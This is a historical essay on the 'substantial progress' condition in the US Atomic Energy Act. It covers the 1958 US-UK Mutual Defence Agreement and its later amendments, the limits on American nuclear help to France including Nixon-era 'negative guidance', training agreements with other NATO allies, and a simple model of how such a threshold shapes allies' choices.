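From this they concluded that "substantial progress" in the law meant knowing how to make a modern hydrogen bomb, but the committee set no such requirement. They guess, more plausibly, that otherwise Congress would still have changed the law, but Britain would have received only fission designs and had much narrower access to American strategic weapons.

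The hydrogen bomb also weakened an old objection in Congress. The committee had resisted cooperation for years because of British spies, above all Klaus Fuchs, the wartime bomb scientist whom British police arrested in 1950. By 1958 the Soviet Union and Britain had both built their own hydrogen bombs, so it was harder to argue that lax British security put a unique American secret at risk.

The Albuquerque talks also made it easier to judge an ally's progress from outside. Britain let American observers measure its tests and described its designs to American experts before it was entitled to anything in return. Britain could take this risk because the Americans were ahead and would learn little that was dangerous to it.

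### The agreement of July 3, 1958

Dulles and Lord Hood, a senior diplomat at the British embassy, signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the day after Eisenhower signed the law. Congress let the shortened thirty-day wait run out without objecting. In the preamble, the governments declared that "both countries have made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons" (UK Government, *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes*, 1958). American law required that finding only about Britain. Applying it to both countries made the agreement look like one between equals.

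On paper, the terms also applied to both governments. Each would share what the two "jointly determined" to be necessary for defense planning, training, intelligence on enemies, delivery systems and military reactors. The rule for weapon design was stricter. The government that held the information decided, after consulting the other, whether the other needed it to improve its weapons. Since the United States held most of the information either side wanted, this rule let it decide item by item what to share.

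Each country could use what it received only for defense plans that served both countries' interests, and could not pass it to a third country without permission. If its engineers used the other country's secrets to make an invention, it had to give that country the patent rights there and a free license for government use elsewhere. Neither side could transfer complete weapons. Either could stop sharing information with a year's notice, but only at the end of the first ten years or any later five-year term.

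The agreement also let Britain buy one complete submarine reactor and ten years' supply of enriched uranium for it. Britain would have been eligible for this part even if it had not built bombs. The reactor went into HMS *Dreadnought*, the first British nuclear submarine, which the navy commissioned in 1963. Rolls-Royce then based the reactors in later British submarines on the American technology.

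### What the scientists told each other

Representatives of the two programs met in Washington on August 27 and 28, 1958. American officials had at first expected to share information only about weapons similar to those Britain already had, which would have left out hydrogen bombs for the time being. Instead they gave details of nine designs, including hydrogen bombs, and the British gave details of seven. At a second meeting in Albuquerque in mid-September, after two of the Grapple Z hydrogen bombs had worked, the two sides exchanged blueprints.

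Macmillan wrote in his diary that the Americans had thought the exchange "would be all give", and that in some respects Britain was as advanced as they were or more so. He had good reason to think well of a deal he called "the Great Prize", but the Atomic Energy Commission's report to the Joint Committee on the August meeting supports him. The Commission found that Britain had reached "an advanced state of weapons research and development" in both fission and hydrogen weapons, and that some British advances would benefit the United States. The Commission was not neutral either, because it wanted the exchange to succeed in Congress.

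Better evidence comes from what people did. After the Americans showed interest in one version of a device Britain was about to test, William Cook, who was running the tests, fired that version on September 11 instead of the one he had planned. British designers soon dropped some of their own work in favor of American designs. John Corner, Aldermaston's senior theoretical physicist, estimated that Britain had gained two years' worth of knowledge.

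The Americans learned most from British work on conventional explosives and electronics, which was at least equal to their own, and from some novel British ideas about weapon design. Aldermaston had also discovered that radiation from one nuclear explosion could disable another warhead nearby, a serious problem for both countries' missiles. Arnold judged that Britain was bound to gain more from the exchanges, but that they were not entirely one-sided.

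From 1959 the two countries worked through joint groups of specialists, with at least fifteen groups in the first year. The groups covered safety, computer codes, metallurgy, accidents and practical matters such as putting out plutonium fires. They still do most of the work under the agreement. Between 2007 and 2009, staff from the British weapons laboratory made about 2,000 visits to American nuclear sites.

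The groups could discuss only what a president had authorized. Presidents issued no new authorizations from 1965 until 1971 or 1972. According to Frank Panton, a British official who had worked on the exchange in Washington, the discussions either dried up or stayed within the limits of earlier authorizations. Neither government had to give notice or break the agreement for this to happen.

### Materials, warheads and a test site

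The UK Government's *Amendment to the Agreement for Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy* (1959), signed on May 7, added weapon parts and the nuclear material for warheads, which the 1958 agreement did not cover. Macmillan told the Commons the same day that the text still had to wait sixty days in Congress, according to Hansard (1959), the official record of Parliament. The amendment took effect on July 20.

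The United States would supply nonnuclear parts and nuclear material on the terms of the 1958 law. Britain would supply nuclear material and equipment to the United States for military purposes. Transfers in both directions could continue until the end of 1969, and later amendments extended that deadline.

The main trade was a barter in which Britain sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium between 1960 and 1979 and received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium. Tritium, a form of hydrogen used in weapons, decays within years, so stocks need regular replacement. Much of the uranium became submarine fuel. In 1958 the Joint Committee had objected to a proposal for the United States to pay $30 a gram for British plutonium that cost $12 a gram to make.

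With American uranium available, Britain stopped enriching uranium for military use at Capenhurst in 1963. Capenhurst was one of the plants that had qualified Britain under the committee's definition, but Britain stayed eligible because the condition depends only on past progress.

The first British weapon to come out of the exchange was Red Snow, which entered service in 1961. It was a version of the American Mark 28 hydrogen bomb warhead that Aldermaston had altered to meet British safety rules. A bomb with Red Snow cost about £500,000, compared with £1.2 million for its predecessor, a very large fission bomb that used far more nuclear material.

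Britain also came to rely on American missiles. It canceled its own long-range missile, Blue Streak, in 1960 and planned to buy the American Skybolt, which the United States then canceled too. In December 1962 Macmillan persuaded a reluctant President Kennedy to sell Britain Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. *The 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement and the 1980 Trident Decision*, by the historian Kristan Stoddart, describes the resulting sales agreement of 1963 as an extension of the existing arrangements. Britain put its own warheads on the missiles, though according to Dombey and Grove the Americans supplied blueprints and nonnuclear parts for a warhead they had made for Polaris.

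Accounts differ on how British the later warheads were. Cathcart reports that Baylis accepted that the first British hydrogen bomb in service may have used an American design, but thought that an all-British one later replaced it. Dombey and Grove think the Americans may have based one of their own bombs on the British WE-177 of 1966. The warhead on Trident, which succeeded Polaris in the 1990s, closely resembles an American one, and most of the money Britain spent on developing and producing it was spent in the United States.

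Britain also needed a test site, since it had given up testing in the atmosphere. It conducted its first underground test in Nevada on March 1, 1962, and 23 more followed. Later in 1962, it let the Americans use Christmas Island in return, and they exploded 24 devices nearby. British tests in Nevada stopped in October 1992, when the United States halted its own nuclear tests.

### From ten-year terms to an open-ended agreement

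For decades, the provisions on transferring parts and materials expired unless the two governments renewed them every five or ten years. In 2004, President George W. Bush sent Congress an extension to the end of 2014 (*Message to the Congress of the United States from President Bush*). Also in 2004, the British American Security Information Council, a disarmament group, published a legal opinion that renewal would breach the promise to disarm in the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The British government rejected the argument.

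The next extension, in 2014, ran for another ten years. The two governments kept the words about substantial progress in the preamble and added, directly after them, that the spread of atomic weapons technology to states and other groups "imperils the defense and security of both nations" (UK Government, 2015). Together, the two clauses fairly summarize the 1958 bargain.

In 2024 the two governments dropped the expiry dates. President Joe Biden sent Congress the amendment with the finding on security and risk that the Act requires (*Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting an Amendment to the 1958 Agreement*, 2024). He based his case on the partnership, the British forces committed to NATO and Britain's intention to keep "viable nuclear forces". He did not argue that the program had again passed any test of progress. The amendment took effect in November.

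It also made the terms on naval reactors mutual. The 1958 text provided for an American sale to Britain, but under the version the UK Government (2024) published, either country may sell the other reactors, parts and fuel.

### Reciprocity and dependence

By most measures Britain got more than it gave. It saved money and years of work, and it gained a test site it could not have replaced at home. The United States received plutonium, some useful ideas, the use of Christmas Island and, less directly, bases close to the Soviet Union. State Department analysts concluded in 1985 that their country had "benefited greatly", and Eisenhower's successors kept renewing the exchange. Still, the American program would have managed without British help, and it is less clear that the British program would have survived on its own. Dombey and Grove think that without American warhead data the British would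 probably have canceled Polaris in the financial crisis of 1965.

If they are right, the rule did more than improve Britain's existing arsenal. It may have kept Britain a nuclear power after it could no longer afford new generations of weapons. The committee in 1958 had been concerned with whether a country could become a nuclear power by itself, and had not asked whether it could afford to remain one.

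In 1949 the United States offered to make bombs for Britain if it cut back its own program. British officials refused because they thought it beneath a first-class power to depend on others for such important weapons. Twenty years later Britain had its own warheads and designers, but it relied on American missiles, an American test site and much American material. It probably could not have secured as favorable a bargain without first building its own bomb. Dombey and Grove note the irony that Britain built a hydrogen bomb to gain influence over American nuclear policy and ended up giving the United States substantial power over British nuclear policy.

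American information also became hard to separate from British. Britain may not pass on what it received, and after years of joint work its officials could rarely prove that a given warhead contained nothing American. In the late 1960s Britain wanted to build a uranium enrichment plant for peaceful purposes with West Germany and the Netherlands. The British components differed substantially from the American designs they resembled, but the United States still claimed, under an older agreement on civil nuclear energy, that the project used American information. Britain resisted, arguing that at some point a technology's national origin had to stop counting, and won. Dombey and Grove could not imagine the Americans accepting that argument about weapons.

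France was the obvious partner for a joint European weapon. Prime Minister Edward Heath was at first keen on nuclear collaboration with the French during the 1970 to 1972 negotiations for Britain to join the European Community. His defense secretary, Lord Carrington, persuaded him that pursuing it was pointless because of Britain's difficulties in "disclosing nuclear information received from the Americans".

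## France and the other allies: what countries below the threshold received

By then France, the partner Heath had hoped for, had spent more than a decade trying to get what Britain had. Charles de Gaulle returned to power in June 1958, a month before Eisenhower signed the new law, and he wanted a nuclear force under French command. Over the following years the United States gave France training data, uranium for a submarine reactor and advice on missiles. It refused to help with warheads, at first because France had not made enough progress and later for other reasons. In the 1970s American officials secretly began to discuss warheads with the French.

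### How many explosions make progress

In autumn 1959, a few months before the first French test, the National Security Council met to settle policy toward France. Most agencies hoped that a nuclear authority shared by the European allies would satisfy French ambitions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that this would stop France from building its own bomb and wanted a quick decision on whether to help the French directly. Gordon Gray, Eisenhower's national security adviser, proposed a study of what to do "if and when France successfully explodes a nuclear device".

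The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 422d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1959) records two officials' objections to the phrase. Secretary of State Christian Herter warned that the legislative history excluded France until it had shown it could do more than set off a single bomb. John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, agreed and opposed any wording that implied one explosion would put France in the nuclear club. Gray gave way and restated the policy, saying that the United States would not help countries join the club but might help them afterward.

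Eisenhower suggested using the law's wording. Gray resisted, because the administration might want to change the law, and a policy that repeated it would make that harder. The version they adopted omitted the threshold and called for an urgent study of "whether and under what circumstances" to strengthen France's nuclear capability.

Randolph Burgess, the ambassador to NATO, wanted to withhold help from France for a different reason. He thought France was out of step with the alliance, and that refusing help would delay its bomb long enough for the allies to work out some controls. French nuclear tests would not have resolved his objection to France's conduct.

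France exploded its first bomb on February 13, 1960, and a second on April 1. Ten days later McCone visited the French atomic energy commissariat in Paris. Pierre Couture, its administrator, asked him how the two tests affected France's eligibility as a nation that had made "substantial progress". He also asked whether the United States would help France organize underground tests, and whether it wanted to send a mission to see how far the French had got.

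McCone turned down all three French requests, according to the Office of the Historian's *Despatch From the Embassy in France to the Department of State* (1960). He said that the law and the Joint Committee's report ruled out a finding that France had made enough progress, and that France would gain nothing for now from an American mission. He said help with testing would make the United States look insincere in the disarmament negotiations at Geneva, and he also thought the French could learn the essentials from published American reports.

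The committee had defined progress by laboratories, factories and trained people, and Couture was offering to show them. But the committee had also written that testing a limited number of weapons was not enough, so McCone could answer without sending a mission. Similar openness had strengthened Britain's case in 1957, but the United States did not accept France's offer.

Bertrand Goldschmidt, another of the commissariat's senior officials, then asked whether France had a better chance of getting enriched uranium for weapons than design information. He stressed how much the French enrichment plant would cost. McCone thought the two could be treated separately and could imagine a favorable answer the following year, but he promised nothing. The 1958 law applied the progress condition to weapons uranium as well as to designs, so McCone either expected Congress to change the law or was being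 polite.

He was much more accommodating on civil matters. He thought any obstacles to supplying highly enriched uranium for Rapsodie, an experimental French reactor, could be overcome. His commission had also just told the French that it would not object if they ordered unclassified parts for the enrichment plant from American companies. France wanted the plant for its bombs, so American companies could lawfully sell unclassified equipment to a weapons program that the American government was not allowed to advise.

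### Eisenhower declines to reread the law

By August 1960 France had offered to cooperate fully in NATO in return for Polaris missiles without warheads, according to the Wilson Center's *Nuclear Sharing* (1960), an archive summary of a meeting between McCone and the heads of the State and Defense Departments. At the Council's meeting the next day, August 25, Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates called France the key to the whole question of nuclear sharing. Acting Secretary of State Douglas Dillon worried that helping France would make the other allies jealous.

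Acting Secretary of State Dillon asked when France would qualify. McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, found this difficult to answer. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 457th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1960), he could say only that a few tests were not enough. McCone knew that France was below the threshold but could not say where the threshold was, although he probably understood the rule as well as anyone in the administration.

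Attorney General William Rogers suggested that the administration could reinterpret the law, and he believed Congress would accept a new reading if officials showed that it served American security. Eisenhower rejected the idea. He preferred to take the case to the committees that dealt with the armed forces, whose chairmen he trusted to give it serious attention. He said that consulting the Joint Committee amounted to "letting politicians tell us how to carry out our defense policy".

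Eisenhower kept to the committee's definition, but not because he liked it. At the 1959 meeting one speaker, almost certainly Eisenhower, had complained that Congress behaved as though the country still had a monopoly of the nuclear secret, and that its stupidity on the subject never ceased to amaze him. The definition had little legal force, the attorney general thought there was a way around it, and the president wanted to help at least some allies. He still chose to ask Congress for a new rule, having already concluded that it would pass nothing on nuclear sharing that summer, with an election coming.

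Eisenhower left office in January 1961 without settling U.S. policy on nuclear aid to France. According to a later State Department summary, this was difficult partly because any policy toward France would set a precedent for the other NATO countries. France also refused to let the United States keep nuclear weapons on French territory for any forces unless France had primary control of the weapons.

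### Training for weapons that Americans guarded

Most allies were not building bombs, so the question of substantial progress never came up for them. They wanted to use American weapons in a war, and section 144b allowed the United States to teach them how. Eight countries without access to weapon designs signed agreements between 1959 and 1962.

| Ally | Agreement | American warheads kept on its soil |
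|---|---|---|
| West Germany, the Netherlands, Greece, Turkey | 1959 | Yes |
| Canada | 1959 | From the end of 1963 |
| Italy | Sent to Congress in January 1961 | Yes |
| France | July 27, 1961 | No, because de Gaulle insisted on control |
| Belgium | May 17, 1962 | Yes |

Under these agreements the United States could share information for the purposes listed in section 144b and transfer secret nonnuclear parts of the wider weapon system. Officials' examples were the lugs and pylons that attach a bomb to an aircraft, the control mechanisms, and dummy bombs for practice. The agreements ruled out the transfer of weapons, parts of weapons or nuclear material.

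Gerald Johnson, the Defense Department's senior official for atomic energy, explained in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Agreement for Cooperation for Mutual Defense Purposes with the Republic of France* (1961) how this fitted NATO's plans. Under an agreement in force since March 1956, NATO's planners received enough data to work out what forces the alliance needed. NATO then divided those forces among its members, and the United States equipped and trained each country's units. Allied crews could do basic training on the equipment they already had. To finish their training, they had to learn how to load the bomb, test it on the aircraft and monitor it in flight, and the United States could not share this information without a bilateral agreement.

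The agreement with Belgium, for example, permitted disclosures without promising any, and what Belgium learned would depend on the weapons it had. Its air force flew F-84 strike aircraft, so Belgian pilots would get the information they needed to complete their nuclear training in that plane. If the newer F-104G replaced it and NATO gave the new aircraft a nuclear role, the Americans might have to share more. Belgium also had Nike antiaircraft missiles, Honest John rockets and 8-inch howitzers, all of which could fire nuclear warheads. In the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1962), a State Department witness testified that military need would determine how much Belgium learned about each.

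American officials also had to approve each disclosure. Eisenhower had delegated this authority in September 1959 to the secretary of defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, who had to make the finding on security and risk jointly. In August 1961 President Kennedy required them to send him every such decision under section 144b, which took effect after fifteen days unless he disapproved.

Canada had its own agreement from May 1959, but it took no warheads for several years. Its government fell in early 1963 in a dispute over whether to accept them, and the next government accepted them under American custody.

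Keeping warheads locked in bunkers under American guard protected them from misuse, but NATO expected to have only minutes to respond to an attack. After touring bases in Europe, McCone told the National Security Council in November 1960 that the procedures the Act required did not permit a proper response, though he did not blame the officers, who were obeying the law. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that the arrangements satisfied NATO's commander, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 467th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1960). Eisenhower wanted every change in the law that would allow a quick response, provided that nobody could start a war by accident.

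Members of the Joint Committee visited bases in seven countries that winter and gave Kennedy a top secret report in February 1961. The committee also recommended that the government consider fitting permissive links to the weapons set aside for certain forces. A permissive link is a lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone with authority releases it, so American control no longer depended entirely on an American guard beside an allied aircraft. By 1962 the State Department wanted links on as many weapons as possible, while several members of the committee urged Kennedy to wait for operating experience before fitting them to everything.

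### Submarines, where the rule did not apply

Congress set no progress condition for military reactors, so submarines show how the United States treated allies when the decision depended only on its own judgment. Dulles offered NATO countries help with nuclear submarines in December 1957. In November 1960 the Council considered requests from the Netherlands, France and Italy. McCone objected that the plan would reveal sensitive information and that the allies could spend the money better elsewhere.

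Eisenhower rejected McCone's view, which he thought "made second class countries of our allies", and he saw no sense in keeping from them what the Russians, who had nuclear submarines, already knew. He approved the plan for countries that were not receiving significant grant aid from the United States. Gates agreed but wanted to move slowly, and the Netherlands, one of the three, seemed to have already withdrawn its request. None of the three ever bought an American submarine reactor, and Britain was the only country that did.

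In a 1959 agreement, the United States promised France enriched uranium for a land-based prototype of a French submarine reactor. But testing the fuel conflicted with another agreement, in which France had promised to use its only suitable test facility solely for peaceful purposes. McCone told the French in 1960 that he expected to find a solution.

### The French agreement of July 1961

The United States and France signed their section 144b agreement in Paris on July 27, 1961. France had tested bombs and the other allies that had signed such agreements had not, but the text did not reflect this difference. According to the Joint Committee's record, officials called the agreement essentially the same as those with the other allies. The French got the title changed from "uses of atomic energy" to the more exact "operation of atomic weapons systems".

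Kennedy sent the agreement to Congress on September 7 and asked it to waive the sixty-day wait. The Soviet Union was threatening the Western position in Berlin, de Gaulle had stood firm, and Kennedy wanted to show that the alliance was united. At the hearing five days later, Senator John Pastore of Rhode Island asked whether the agreement changed the policy of not helping France develop and test nuclear weapons. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had just accused the Americans of giving such help. The State Department's witness, U. Alexis Johnson, said the agreement did not change the policy in any way. John Graham of the Atomic Energy Commission testified that the French and American weapons programs had developed separately, and that the United States had never helped the French design or test weapons.

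Other members worried more about French cooperation than about French bombs. France had withdrawn naval units from NATO command, and American squadrons had left French bases because de Gaulle would not accept their nuclear weapons there on American terms. Representative James Van Zandt of Pennsylvania asked whether the negotiators had raised either matter, and they had not. Pastore suggested that the deal was the best available for the time being, and Gerald Johnson agreed.

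France thus had less than the allies without a bomb in one respect, because it had no American warheads on its own soil. French squadrons in West Germany did later train to carry American bombs kept there. France's own weapons program could not lawfully benefit from the agreement. The French could use what they learned only for defense plans that served both countries, and any resulting invention had to be free for the Americans to use.

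### Kennedy says France has qualified

Two years later, at a press conference on August 1, 1963, Kennedy answered the question that McCone could not. He stated categorically that he recognized France as a nuclear power under the terms of the Atomic Energy Act, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. May Offer Nuclear Assistance To France*. The Act's wording was different, but he plainly meant that France now met the condition that only Britain had met before. Congress had not changed that wording since 1958, but France had continued testing and the United States had a different president.

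Kennedy also had diplomatic aims in making the announcement. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were about to sign a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and he said that Washington and London had been in touch with Paris about how cooperation might develop if there were a test ban. He wanted French help with the defense of NATO as well. In December 1962, after selling Polaris missiles to Britain, he had offered them to France, but de Gaulle had refused because he was unwilling to put a French force under NATO, as Britain had done with its own. Kennedy told reporters that the problem involved both how the Act was interpreted and how the West should organize its defense.

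George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued a week later against trying again. According to the archive's summary of his *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle* (1963), he thought that de Gaulle would accept help only without political conditions, and that such help would jeopardize American interests in Europe and NATO. His objection did not depend on how much progress France had made with nuclear weapons.

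No agreement to share weapon designs followed. De Gaulle wanted American help but not the integration Kennedy asked for in return, so neither had a reason to put an agreement before Congress. France did not sign the test ban, and in 1966 it left NATO's integrated military command. From 1959 to 1960 the "substantial progress" condition excluded France, and American officials who disagreed about France all treated it as binding. From 1963 the condition was no longer the obstacle, but France still received nothing under it.

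### "Negative guidance"

The next American offer came from President Richard Nixon, who thought a stronger French force was in the American interest. De Gaulle had resigned in 1969. In December 1969 the French asked the Pentagon for help with their ballistic missiles, and in February 1970 Nixon and the new French president, Georges Pompidou, tacitly agreed on nuclear cooperation. Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 26. maj 2011* (2011) reprints the source for these dates, a release by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. According to the Wilson Center's *French Nuclear History*, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, recommended only limited technical help with missiles in March 1971. The United States would make existing French missiles more reliable but not help develop new ones.

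American assistance with French missiles went smoothly. American engineers helped the French bond solid fuel to the missile casing, fix the guidance gyroscopes and stop nitrogen tanks from corroding. The Act did not treat this work as weapon design. But by 1973 the French wanted to build smaller warheads for the next generation of missiles, and the Act applied in full to that work.

On June 1, 1973, Nixon offered Pompidou help with the French nuclear program and told him it carried no "political price", according to the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*. But in August, Kissinger told James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, that he wanted to whet French appetites while giving away only "tidbits", and to use France to break up the common front of the European allies. He also wanted the French force to be good, because he feared that its failure might bring a neutralist government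 to power in Paris. At the same meeting, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, John Foster, a physicist who had run one of the two American weapons laboratories, suggested that the best way to speed up French progress was to look at their designs, without any commitment. The French defense minister, Robert Galley, had already asked whether the Americans could tell his people if they were on the right track.

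Kissinger put the idea to Galley at the president's house in California on August 31, according to a second *Memorandum of Conversation* from the Office of the Historian. "We can critique what you are doing," he said. He suggested it could be like a seminar, in which the French would describe three possibilities and the Americans would say which were wrong or too complicated. Officials came to call this negative guidance.

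The method matters because the French most wanted to know which of their three approaches to the primary, the fission stage of a hydrogen warhead, to choose. Suppose an American who has seen the results of hundreds of tests hears all three described and says that the first will not work and the second is a waste of money. Without receiving a drawing or figure, the French designer now knows to build the third and can skip the tests that would have eliminated the other two.

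Whether this was legal depended on whether an opinion about a foreign design counts as Restricted Data. The definition covered "all data" on the design of atomic weapons, and an answer that draws on secret American tests looks very much like data. Galley asked whether advice on choosing between two triggers would need approval from Congress, and Foster replied, "I don't think so." Schlesinger was more cautious when he saw Galley in Washington on September 24. He thought the Americans could "probably" give negative guidance without violating the law, but called it a delicate matter. According to *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* (1973), the Defense Department did not want to go ahead without a formal presidential decision.

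In explaining the legal problem, Schlesinger read Galley the clause about an ally's substantial and material contributions to mutual defense. He also mentioned the president's finding on risk, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose constraints he found obscure. He did not mention substantial progress. France had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968, and nobody doubted that it had a weapons industry. The obstacles were that France had left NATO's military command and that a lawful exchange required a written agreement, which Congress could examine for sixty days. Kissinger had told Galley that this was "a bad year" for going to Congress. Nixon was by then deep in the Watergate scandal.

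Secrecy also suited the French, because de Gaulle's successors still told voters that France made its own deterrent. Galley said that no written trace of American help would remain. His officials planned to present American advice to French engineers as conclusions from French tests. The Americans would keep a single file, in one general's office.

Galley also said that the French would not be asking for help if they had never designed a warhead. Negative guidance is useless to a country with no designs to criticize, so the method had its own progress condition, which Congress did not need to define. Galley was prepared to share all of France's atomic data to get the advice, and the Americans would have learned more about the French program from that data than from Couture's rejected inspection in 1960.

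### What the Act still blocked

It is uncertain how much negative guidance France got in those years. Richard Ullman of Princeton revealed the program in 1989, drawing on interviews with former officials. He reported that Washington had helped the French perfect their warheads "20-questions style", as a release carried by History News Network put it (*Documents from Nixon and Ford Administrations Show U.S. Assistance for French Nuclear*, 2011). The documents show that Washington offered a good deal of help but delivered very little. Days after the September meeting, Brent Scowcroft, Kissinger's deputy, understood that Schlesinger would go no further on warheads without word from Kissinger. In March 1974 the Defense Department slowed even the missile and safety programs to show displeasure with French policy. Early in 1975 Kissinger told President Gerald Ford that some help was possible but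 that "warhead guidance is difficult", and suggested leaving it to last, according to a third *Memorandum of Conversation* from the Office of the Historian.

France had by then sent a long list of requests, including help with warhead design and the testing of French devices in Nevada. Kissinger told Ford in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that many of them would need approval from Congress. In 1973 he had told Galley that the use of American test sites was agreed, subject to a word with a few congressmen. The directive that Ford approved in June 1975, *National Security Decision Memorandum 299, 'Cooperation with France'* (Wilson Center, 1975), forbade the United States to accept French nuclear devices of any type for testing, but allowed advice on nuclear safety and underground testing. In the directive, Kissinger also instructed officials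 to inform the Joint Committee that the program would involve no exchange of Restricted Data.

Ford was more generous with missiles. A separate order of the same day, summarized in Ford's *Missile Cooperation with France* (1975), extended American help to new French missiles, devices for getting past Soviet defenses and intelligence about those defenses. The boundary between missile and warhead was not always clear. The French had sent samples of the material that shields a warhead as it reenters the atmosphere, and wanted the Americans to expose the samples to radiation from a nuclear test in Nevada. Officials told the French in 1975 that there were "problems under the Atomic Energy Act", according to the Office of the Historian, but Ford decided the next year to go ahead.

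The United States continued to refuse France help with warheads. In November 1975 Helmut Sonnenfeldt, Kissinger's adviser, told a French official that help with the design of a booster trigger was not authorized because it conflicted with the Act, according to the Wilson Center's *Meeting with M. Conze of France, November 24, 1975* (1975). Negative guidance was supposed to answer exactly this kind of question without breaking the law. Three months earlier the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, was still asking Ford for negative guidance on submarines and on missiles with several warheads.

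By 1976 the missile and safety programs had become large enough to trouble Donald Rumsfeld, who had replaced Schlesinger. He wrote in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Rumsfeld to President Ford* that France could develop the technology on its own in time, but that American help could save it "up to three to five years" and considerable expense. He feared that visible help to a country outside NATO's military command would set a harmful example to those inside it. Ford allowed the review Rumsfeld wanted but did not change course.

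The United States did give France negative guidance at some point. Giscard described it in memoirs published in 1991, as the French analyst Bruno Tertrais notes in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*. Tertrais thinks Washington may have violated the spirit of American law on some issues, and at times its letter. He adds that, as far as outsiders know, the Americans never gave France a warhead design or anything else it could not have developed itself.

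In 1985 France and the United States amended their 1961 agreement, which was meant for training French crews to carry American bombs. According to Tertrais, the amendment widened their nuclear exchanges and brought them into line with American law. France got cooperation on that footing twenty-two years after Kennedy's press conference, whereas Britain had signed its agreement the day after the law changed in 1958. France and the United States updated their agreement in 1996, as both prepared to stop testing.

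## What a capability threshold gives allies a reason to do

The Joint Committee wrote the substantial progress condition so that American designs would not turn any ally into a nuclear power. But the condition also offered a reward to any ally that became a nuclear power on its own, and the French officials who asked in 1960 whether two tests were enough to meet it had plainly noticed this. How much the reward mattered depends on what each ally would have done without it. Simple arithmetic shows which allies it could sway.

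### The ally's choice

Let B be what an ally would gain from having its own nuclear weapons, in safety, influence and prestige. Let C be what it would still have to spend to pass the threshold, including political costs such as protests at home or a quarrel with Washington. Once past it, the ally might receive American designs, which would let it skip tests and build better weapons for less. Call the worth of those designs V, and the ally's own estimate of its chance of getting them p. The ally builds if

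B + pV > C

Suppose that for one ally B is 60, C is 80 and V is 50. Only the proportions matter. With no prospect of sharing, the ally would lose 20 by building, so it does not build. If it were certain of American help, it would gain 30 by building. It breaks even when 50p equals 20, so it builds if it thinks the chance of sharing is better than 0.4.

C counts only future spending, so a country that has already paid for plutonium reactors has a much smaller C than one starting from nothing, even if their total spending is the same.

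### Three policies

The United States could have shared designs with no ally, with every ally, or only with allies above a capability threshold. The table compares these policies for the ally in the example. It assumes p is 0.6 under the threshold rule and that an ally receiving American designs at the start saves 15 on the way to the threshold.

| American policy | Gain from building | Cost of building | Does this ally build? | Allies build if their own C is below |
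|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never share designs | 60 | 80 | No | 60 |
| Share above a threshold | 90 | 80 | Yes | 90 |
| Share with every ally | 110 | 65 | Yes | 125 |

If the only aim is to limit the number of nuclear powers, refusing everyone works best and sharing with everyone works worst. The threshold rule falls in between because an ally must first pay for its own program and cannot be sure of getting help afterward. In 1958, though, refusing everyone would have meant turning away Britain, which already had the bomb.

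The last column also shows which allies the threshold rule affects. An ally with a cost below 60 would build anyway and receives the designs as a bonus. An ally with a cost above 90 is too far from the threshold for the bonus to make building worthwhile. The rule changes the decision only for allies with costs between 60 and 90, which would build with the bonus but not without it.

### France decided first

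France would almost certainly have built nuclear weapons anyway. In 1952 it announced a five-year plan for large plutonium reactors at Marcoule, in southern France, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *French Nuclear Program* (2017). A 1964 overview, *French Nuclear Weapons Program*, dates the turn toward weapons to 1954 and attributes it to the discovery of large uranium deposits, which would have lowered C. In *Atomic Assurance* (2018), the political scientist Alexander Lanoszka argues that security was a primary motive. He writes that French leaders were disappointed that the United States had not used nuclear weapons to help them in Indochina, and that the hard American line during the Suez crisis of 1956 left a deep impression. The head of the French armed forces thought that only countries with their own arsenals would keep any autonomy in defense.

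By 1957 France was setting up a test site in the Sahara. In April 1958, before de Gaulle returned to power and while Congress was still working on the amendment, the French government set a deadline of 1960 for its first test.

*Nuclear Weapons Production in Fourth Countries*, a State Department intelligence paper from May 1957, noted that France had begun to make plutonium in weapons quantities. It judged that the cost would probably not be crucial if France wanted the bomb for prestige or foreign policy. In the model's terms, B was high and France had already paid much of C.

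Hopes of American help did play some part, but they predated the 1958 condition, so it cannot have created them. Lanoszka reports that in 1957 some French officials were anxious not to upset Washington because they wanted, and expected, American assistance with their program. They were too optimistic, since according to the museum the United States and Britain agreed that same year to share nothing from their nuclear programs with France or West Germany. The expectation of help may have made the French program look cheaper than it was.

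The rule may have had more effect on what France built after its first bomb. At the April 1960 meeting in Paris, Francis Perrin, the scientific head of the French commissariat, told McCone that France had already spent "very sizeable" sums on its uranium enrichment plant but would not make its heaviest commitments until late that year, according to the Office of the Historian. American uranium might have persuaded France to build a smaller plant or none. McCone answered that no formal steps would be needed before the end of the year, and France went ahead. Britain, which had qualified, stopped enriching uranium for military use three years later because it could get American uranium. So refusing to help an ally that is determined to build can leave it with more capacity than helping would have.

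### Canada, Sweden, West Germany and Italy

If the rule had pushed allies to build nuclear weapons, Canada should have been affected. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Production in Fourth Countries* (1957) estimated when several countries could make a first weapon using only their own resources. Canada could do it within a year of deciding to, France in 1958 and Sweden in 1961. West Germany could start within five years if it had access to high-grade uranium.

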